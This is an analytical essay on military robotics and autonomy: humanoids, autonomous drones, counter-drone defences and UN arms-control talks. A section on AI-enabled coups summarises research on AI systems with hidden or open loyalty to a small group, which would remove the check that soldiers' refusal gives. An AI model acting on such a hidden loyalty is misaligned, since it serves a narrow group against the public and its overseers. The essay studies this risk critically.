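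Thirty thousand robots at $15,000 each would cost $450 million, about 6 percent of what Ukraine committed to drones in the first half of 2026, so money is not the main obstacle. The unit price is not absurd either, since Unitree's G1 launched at $16,000. But the G1 is small and built for laboratories, and nobody sells a waterproof humanoid that can carry a wounded man for $15,000.

### A sprint in Beijing

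Sport provides the strongest evidence that humanoids are improving faster than sceptics think. Thompson (2026) reports in *Humanoid 'Olympics' reveal why the US can't compete with China's robots* that the second World Humanoid Robot Games opened on 21 August 2026 in Beijing's National Speed Skating Oval. A robot named Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, against Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58.

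Walia (2026), a robotics researcher, argues in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* that the run shows the mechanical problems of humanoids, including their motors, sensors and balance, are now largely solved. At sprinting speed, each footfall hits the machine with great force, and the controller has milliseconds to correct an error. A robot that can withstand this for 100 metres has strong joints and very fast control, and none could do it a few years ago.

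Tiangong Ultra's sprint did not test most of what a soldier's legs have to do. The robot ran for less than nine seconds, too short a time to overheat a motor or drain a battery. It carried no load, and the indoor track was flat and predictable. Another humanoid, which walked through an industrial park over stairs and grass, moved at roughly a twentieth of that speed. They are different machines, but the gap is a fair sign of how much harder it is to move over varied ground, and a shelled village would be harder to cross than an industrial park.

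Aaron Johnson, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Baptista that many variables on a battlefield challenge robots in unpredictable ways. Even at the games, robots lurched over the finish line and fell. Walia is probably right about motors and reflexes, but too optimistic if "mechanical problems" includes heat, water, endurance and hands.

His more important point is that China now has companies that can supply all the motors, gears, sensors, control software and test facilities needed for a sprinting humanoid. These must all work together. The basic machine is therefore likely to keep improving quickly, whatever any army decides to do with it.

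### The case for the human shape

Infantry fight in places built for people. A human-sized robot with hands could in principle use the stairs, doors and light switches in buildings, the ladders and hatches on ships, and the seats and pedals in vehicles without anyone redesigning them. It could also use tools and weapons that armies already own by the million. Politis' *Robot Soldiers?* lists the same advantages but calls armed use a distant prospect. Pathak stresses the insides of buildings, where soldiers die in doorways and corridors, and LeBlanc mentions bunkers that drones can't reach. The US Marine Corps planned tests in which a Phantom would learn to place breaching explosives on doors, a job that leaves a soldier very exposed.

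A less obvious argument for the humanoid shape is that it makes remote control easier. Gizmodo argued this years ago, when Honda's ASIMO was the state of the art. A humanoid's arms and legs match the operator's own, so the operator can control it by moving their body, which is easier than steering an unfamiliar machine with joysticks. The Fuxi's control system relies on this match. Developers can also use recordings of people at work to train a humanoid to do the job by itself.

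LeBlanc adds that a Phantom's heat signature resembles a person's and could confuse the enemy. Wu agrees and considers this a strength. In Ukraine it looks more like a weakness, because Russian drone crews hunt people all day, and a $150,000 robot that looks like a soldier through a thermal camera will attract the same $500 drones.

Wu's other argument for humanoid robots is that armies are short of soldiers. The US Army met only 75 percent of its recruiting goal in 2022, and the Czech army met 56 percent in 2021. The shortage is a good reason to buy robots, but it applies equally to tracked and humanoid ones.

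Parakilas disputes the case for the human shape, mainly with evidence from Ukraine. He doesn't expect combat humanoids in the near term, though he grants that it would be foolish to rule out rapid progress. Wheeled and tracked machines are simpler and cheaper, sit lower to the ground and may survive longer. Power, communications and electronic warfare remain serious obstacles for every robot at the front, and a humanoid has less room than most for extra batteries.

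The cost gap is large for the supply job that the Phantoms tried in Ukraine. This comparison assumes that each machine survives 7.5 trips, the poorly sourced average for Ukrainian supply robots.

| Machine | Price | Load | Cost per kg delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian supply robot | $17,500 | 250 kg | $9 |
| Phantom MK-1 | $150,000 | 20 kg | $1,000 |
| Fedorov's lowest target price, with the MK-1's load | $10,000 | 20 kg | $67 |
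| Phantom MK-2, if it meets every target | $20,000 | 80 kg | $33 |

Even if Foundation delivers everything it has promised, its next robot would cost more than three times as much per kilogram as an existing cart. A humanoid would have to justify the extra cost on the last few metres, where the cart can't go.

Some critics doubt that military robots should be shaped like people. Spayne, a weapons engineer, told Metro that tanks didn't look like horses, meaning that a machine need not resemble what it replaces, though he could see humanoids doing rescue work. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, said in an older Army Technology feature that tank-like and flying robots seemed much more useful to armies. Samia Nefti-Meziani of the University of Salford disagreed with him about the general case, but both accepted that a humanoid would have an advantage in spaces designed for people.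 Sharkey's example was a robot that boards a ship, walks down the stairs and takes over a console. Juo-Min Chou, the Taiwanese researcher who prefers cheaper machines for scouting and supply, says humanoids could become useful in buildings, tunnels and ship interiors if their balance, perception and endurance improve.

Experts disagree less about humanoid robots than their headlines suggest. Few argue that a humanoid is the best machine for crossing a field, or deny that legs are an advantage on stairs. They disagree about how much fighting happens in places that seem to require a human shape, and whether cheaper machines could reach those places too. A robot dog can climb stairs, a small drone can fly through a window, and a tracked vehicle with an arm can open some doors.

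Walls and earth block radio, so a remotely controlled humanoid loses its link in the tunnels and cellars where its shape would help most. Russia's Uran-9 also had trouble with its link in built-up areas. A drone with terminal guidance needs its pilot only until he has marked the target, whereas an operator working a humanoid's hands needs a good picture and a steady link throughout the job. A cable prevents jamming but can snag on every corner of a staircase. The alternative is a robot that can find its way through a wrecked building and tell soldiers from residents without help, which no trial described here has tested.

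The case for humanoids is strongest where someone has already brought the robot indoors, the communications link is good and the work consists of small jobs on equipment built for human hands. The simple tasks on Fedorov's list, such as reloading a gun, replacing a battery and installing a sensor, are jobs of this kind. The machine-gun robot that reportedly held part of the Ukrainian line for 45 days needed ammunition and maintenance every 48 hours. A humanoid in the same dugout, charging from the same batteries, could in theory do that work without having to walk 10 km, carry much or decide whether to kill anyone. A simpler arm bolted to the gun robot might manage the reloading, but it would struggle with a jammed belt, a broken cable or a flooded floor, as would any humanoid on sale today. A humanoid that could handle such problems might keep a gun working that would otherwise stop, without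 ever firing a weapon itself.

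## Expert arguments about where military autonomy is heading

Hardly anyone now disputes that a drone can attack without a pilot, but specialists still argue about when armies will rely on that ability and whether defenders can catch up. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy in weapons, argued in an essay excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), that people who agree about what a weapon can do often disagree about what will come of it. He thought such disagreements had as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering.

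### Drones without pilots

The best-known forecast comes from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until early 2024. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, he expects that by 2027 technology will take people "fully or partially" out of both steering weapons and choosing their targets. The same article reports that he thinks this change will make large offensives possible again, fought with "totally ruthless" autonomous weapons.

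The word "partially" makes this forecast hard to get wrong. Terminal guidance already replaces the pilot for the last few hundred metres, so if that counts, the forecast had come true before he made it. A stricter reading would require drones to choose their own targets routinely, and the public evidence for that is one strike in Zaporizhzhia, one claimed Ukrainian test and some Ukrainian reports about Russian drones.

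Ukraine has good reasons to want autonomous weapons, since jamming cuts pilots off from their drones and Russia has more soldiers to lose. Price isn't much of an obstacle. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, put simple targeting software at about $150 per drone in 2025. But it is doubtful that the software works well enough. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said that year that it had trouble with trees and could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. His crews found it most useful on targets that were already burning.

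Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones to March 2024. By June, interest in Ukraine had fallen sharply because another company had sold cheap kits without training and soldiers concluded that the guidance didn't work. Interest in terminal guidance has since recovered, but it is harder for a drone to pick its own targets than to follow one a pilot has marked.

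The strongest objection to Zaluzhnyi is that armies may keep finding ways to leave a person in control. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, argued that Russia's fibre-optic cables had worked far better than AI targeting. Russia also chose live control at long range when it was available. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Russian long-range drones that pilots steered by live video over Starlink until Ukraine got their access restricted in February 2026. Unlike a cruise missile, a drone with a live pilot can look around and change targets.

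But that episode also shows why armies want autonomy, since nobody can cut off a drone that needs no link the way a foreign company could cut off the pilots. Ukrainian officials and developers also expect software to run hundreds of drones at once, while a human pilot struggles with more than five. The swarms used in combat so far have been far smaller than the hundreds they expect.

American military autonomy programmes can move slowly. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months under a programme called Replicator. Peter Layton, an Australian defence analyst, compared it to the launch of HMS Dreadnought in 1906, which made every older battleship obsolete. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the programme had fallen short by late 2025. The new Autonomous Warfare Command also has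 a tight schedule. Vincent reports that the Pentagon must send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress doesn't pass a law.

Autonomy could still spread faster than any of these programmes, because some weapons already have most of the software. Tan cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, which can recognise targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Removing that requirement would take a decision and perhaps a software update, but no new factory. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, warns in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that military institutions approve hardware and were never set up for a machine that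 gains new abilities a week after they buy it.

Zaluzhnyi is therefore probably right about where autonomy is heading but too early on the date. At the June 2026 rate, 1 percent of Ukraine's strikes would be about 2,000 a month. It seems possible that drones that choose their own targets will make that many by the end of 2027, which would far exceed anything in public reports so far. They seem unlikely to make a majority of strikes by then.

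### The Slaughterbots dispute

In November 2017, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released *Slaughterbots*, a short film, to coincide with UN talks. In it, tiny drones fly up to people's heads and kill them with small explosives, and terrorists soon get hold of the weapon. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped make the film with the Future of Life Institute.

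Killing thousands of people with rifles takes many soldiers, but Russell worried that one person could launch as many weapons as he could buy if they needed no operators. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction", and pointed out that a new M1A2 tank cost around $9 million. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, he predicted swarms rather than pilotless versions of today's warplanes.

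Scharre replied within weeks, calling the film good propaganda and "very much science fiction", according to CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed, but listed four assumptions in the plot that he found questionable or fanciful (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). Events in the nine years since are relevant to all four.

| What Scharre said the film assumed | What had happened by December 2026 |
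|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction | Ukraine can build more than 8 million FPV drones a year. They are larger than the film's, nearly all have pilots, and armies use them mainly against soldiers |
| No effective defences exist | Ukraine stops most long-range drones, but soldiers and civilians near the front remain exposed |
| Governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | About 90 armed groups attacked with drones in 2023. They could buy many of the parts openly |
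| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | The attack in Homs killed 89 people, but was exceptional. No armed group is known to have used an autonomous swarm |

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (bitwrench, 2018) quotes their conclusion. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They argued that an arms race would shift power from states to groups not bound by treaties, and that the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's doubts about a ban.

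Scharre ended the exchange by conceding some ground. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he wrote that several armed groups had launched saturation attacks with drones in the previous few weeks. In one of them, that January, 13 home-made drones flew at Russian bases in Syria.

Russell was right about the kind of weapon, since small, cheap and numerous machines have come to dominate a major war and robotic tanks have hardly mattered. Scharre has been right that the film's catastrophe would not follow quickly. Most drones hurt nobody and most strikes need a crew, so killing on the scale seen in Ukraine still takes a state with factories and thousands of trained people. Russell argues that software will remove the crews, but what would happen then is untested. His claim about a ban is also untested, because states have never agreed on one.

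### How far defences can blunt drones

Philip Breedlove, a retired general who was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told The Cipher Brief that warfare consists of new weapons, the reaction to them and the reaction to that reaction. Some scholars think this cycle makes talk of a drone revolution premature. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues in International Security, studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that air warfare was still a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming. Stephen Biddle of Columbia University argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the war in Ukraine looked more like earlier wars than enthusiasts claimed, partly because soldiers adapt by dispersing and taking cover.

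The best reply to both arguments is that they predate the main effect of small drones. The 2022 study dealt largely with drones that drop bombs and return to base, such as Turkey's TB2. Drones caused few of the casualties in Ukraine in 2022 but most of them by 2025.

Biddle could answer that a weapon can cause a large share of casualties without deciding a war. Years of drone strikes have not produced a breakthrough for either army. This is a fair defence of his thesis, but a weapon that barely changes strategy can still be the most likely way for a soldier to die.

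Defences work best against long-range drones, and small improvements in interception matter a lot. Ukraine intercepted 82 percent of them in November. Raising that to 91 percent would halve the number that got through, and Russia would have to launch twice as many to do the same damage.

Interceptor drones have made it affordable to shoot down Shaheds. Press reports commonly put the price of a Ukrainian interceptor at around $2,500. If half of them hit, stopping a Shahed costs $5,000, while building one costs perhaps $35,000. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, the price of more than 100 Shaheds. In Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU*, Brigadier General Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's forces, said that future interceptors would need only a target's exact coordinates and that current software removes up to half of the false targets from sensor data.

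Interceptors are uneconomical against FPV drones, however, because they cost several times as much as their targets. Armies rely instead on jammers, guns and nets, including long net tunnels over supply roads. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many drones the nets stop. Trucks can still hardly use the roads nearest the front, which suggests that these measures reduce the danger without removing it.

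Laser and microwave weapons could make each shot at a drone very cheap. The British government says its DragonFire laser costs about £10 to fire, and Israel's forces received their first Iron Beam laser in December 2025. A laser has to hold its beam on one drone at a time, and fog or dust weakens it. A microwave weapon can disable many drones at once by overloading their electronics, but only at short range. The American company Epirus said its Leonidas system stopped all 61 drones in an August 2025 demonstration, 49 of them with a single pulse, but the company ran the demonstration and knew what to expect. There appear to be no reliable figures for how often either type of weapon succeeds in combat.

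Buying such weapons also takes time. General Erik Kurilla, then head of US Central Command, called for microwave defences against swarms in March 2024. More than two years later, the Pentagon was still trying to speed up its approvals for counter-drone weapons, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

Better defences against drones would do little to help humanoids. Any weapon that can hit a small drone flying at 100 km/h can also hit a robot walking at 5 km/h, and so can a rifle. If defenders did clear drones from the air over the front, trucks and tracked robots would benefit first.

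### Machines that direct soldiers

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, and Adam Henschke of the University of Twente in the Netherlands expect more "minotaurs", teams in which a machine does the thinking and people supply the body. Military doctrine instead imagines "centaurs", in which a human directs the machines. Sparrow and Henschke published their argument in Parameters, the journal of the US Army War College, and Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future* summarises it.

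They argue that AI is improving faster than robotics and that the mental work of war is easier to automate than the physical work. Teams of people directed by AI should therefore beat teams of robots directed by people, and armies that want to win will adopt the AI-directed teams. Their civilian example is Amazon's warehouses, where software decides what to fetch and people fetch it. Their military example is Ukrainian software that assigns targets to weapons much as Uber assigns drivers to passengers.

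Since then Ukraine has moved further in this direction. Its defence AI chief, Tsvok, wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level from front-line units to strategic command, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. Lebedenko wants algorithms to assign tasks to suitable weapons. Israel has used a system called Lavender to identify tens of thousands of targets in Gaza, while people carried out the strikes.

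All of these systems arguably only advise. A Ukrainian officer can ignore a recommendation, which an Amazon picker can't easily do. But the officer's approval may become a formality if the system produces targets faster than anyone can check them. The better the system performs, the harder it will be to justify overruling it.

A more serious problem for Sparrow and Henschke's forecast is that a weapon doesn't need a human body. They are right that machines still struggle with stairs, tools and mud, but FPV drones avoid these by flying. Drones have taken over much of the killing while people still do most of the thinking, which is closer to the centaur (humans directing machines) than the minotaur (machines directing humans). The forecast does fit the work left to the infantry, such as holding cellars and servicing machines.

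"Thinking" also covers tasks of very different difficulty. Matching a list of targets to a list of available weapons is a well-defined problem that software handles well. Deciding whether a blurred shape under trees is a truck is harder, as Volkov's crews found. The evidence supports Sparrow and Henschke's claims about planning and the human body more than their claims about perception.

They have doubts about the future they describe. Following a machine's orders might save soldiers' lives, which would be a moral reason to do it, but they question whether a machine should have the authority to send people to their deaths and whether such an order treats soldiers as tools.

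### Robots and the people a ruler depends on

Robots that can do a soldier's or police officer's job could help a small group seize or keep power, a danger separate from battlefield deaths. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argue that even dictators need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse to follow orders or carry out policy. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed only one person or a small group, that check would disappear. They worry about systems openly loyal to a leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable AI.

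Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has mattered in the past. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days. But when Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in May 1989, the Chinese army went in without him. Still, a ruler who can't be sure soldiers will obey has to be careful, and machines could remove that uncertainty.

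Even if humanoids never become good battlefield weapons and would lose a fight to a drone, they could help a ruler govern a hostile population. That requires searching houses, standing at checkpoints, making arrests and guarding prisoners. Much of this work takes place in buildings, and killing everyone present would defeat its purpose.

Drones and ground robots could already do part of this. Around Kherson, Russian drone crews drove thousands of people from their homes, so drones can empty an area without troops occupying it. Drones could also enforce a curfew, seal a road or kill a rival, and a ground robot with a gun can cover a street. Bonnie Docherty, who directs Harvard's Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative, expects autonomous weapons to spread to law enforcement and border control.

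Drones and ground robots can make people flee, hide or give up, but can't easily make them do anything else. In Euromaidan Press' *Frontline in Ukraine reduced to “robotic kill zone,” Zaluzhnyi says* (2026), Zaluzhnyi says robots now take prisoners. In the best-documented case, though, the Russians chose to surrender. If they had stayed in their dugout, the robots could have killed them but not captured them.

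Much of the work of repression isn't physical. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of around 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and many of them watched, listened and kept files. Software can do much of that work. A ruler might therefore need far fewer loyal people well before humanoids can search a flat, though human police would still make the arrests. This would be a police version of Sparrow and Henschke's "minotaur", in which machines direct humans.

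Crews who fly drones by remote control can still refuse orders. But a ruler could choose a few hundred operators for their loyalty, as rulers have long done with palace guards, and those operators could threaten far more people than guards with rifles could. Drones could therefore make a coup easier before they become autonomous, and autonomy would then remove the need for loyal operators.

The argument is weakest on supply, because robots need electricity, spare parts, repairs and software updates, and the people who provide these can also refuse. Today's robots break down often enough that a robot police force before 2030 would need many technicians. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with much more advanced AI, which might do that work itself, so the present state of robots is more a reason to doubt an early date than to doubt their argument.

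### Rules for what a weapon decides

Most governments that want new rules want them to apply to what a weapon does, whatever it looks like. The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) drafted such a definition in its *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Nigeria's delegate praised the definition as technologically neutral, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC (2026) called it essential and urged states not to narrow it.

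The case for this approach is strong because a rule about humanoids would cover a harmless warehouse robot but not the Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

The main difficulty is that outsiders can't see whether a weapon is operating autonomously. Mako notes that an autonomous drone may leave no video or operator's log, so violations would be hard to prove and easy to deny. States also haven't agreed on what selecting a target means. *Target Selection by Machines*, a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes how the expert group dropped the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December without settling the question. Tan gives the example of a commander who sends drones against a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the commander selected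 those tanks. Breedlove, by contrast, argues that no weapon is truly autonomous because people choose the area, train the software and set its rules.

A rule about autonomous targeting would also not cover piloted drones, which have caused nearly all the deaths so far. International law already forbids the crimes the Russian crews committed around Kherson, but that law needs enforcement, which a treaty on autonomy would not provide.

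Negotiations went badly for the treaty's supporters in 2026. In September, on the last day of the expert group's talks in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted from the text, according to the Washington Post. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) summarise the report. The deleted safeguards would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably, and people to review targets that AI had chosen. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes. Some of the deleted language resembled the Pentagon's directive, so the United States was opposing international rules close to those it had set for itself.

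Human Rights Watch still considered the weakened text a sufficient basis for a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The decision fell to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended on 21 November. By then, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

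Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International and is openly critical of the outcome, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The majority had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At around two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

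The conference gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

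A treaty is therefore unlikely to restrain anyone before the end of 2029. The same convention's protocol on blinding laser weapons took almost three years to come into force after states adopted it in October 1995, even though it was far less contentious. States could negotiate outside the convention, as they did to ban landmines, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

National policy is the more immediate constraint. Tan interprets Pentagon policy as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no report suggests that it has deployed one. However, the Pentagon has never directly said that it doesn't authorise such weapons, and it is rewriting the directive.

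Companies can set limits of their own, as Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, tried to do in February 2026. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence but that current AI models weren't reliable enough to run them. The department argued that the law and its own policies should set the limits, not a supplier. When Anthropic refused to give way, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

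The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should decide, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier's conditions. But American law doesn't forbid fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" would include them. The only limit would be a directive that the administration can change without Congress. Amodei's claim about reliability fits the evidence from Ukraine, where much simpler software still confuses puddles with vehicles.

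Anthropic's refusal would not have stopped a drone like the Molniya, because a small team can train that kind of targeting software without help from a leading AI company. Large models are more likely to matter in headquarters, where they can sort intelligence, propose targets and assign weapons to them. If a person then approves each strike, the weapon isn't autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, even if software chose every target.
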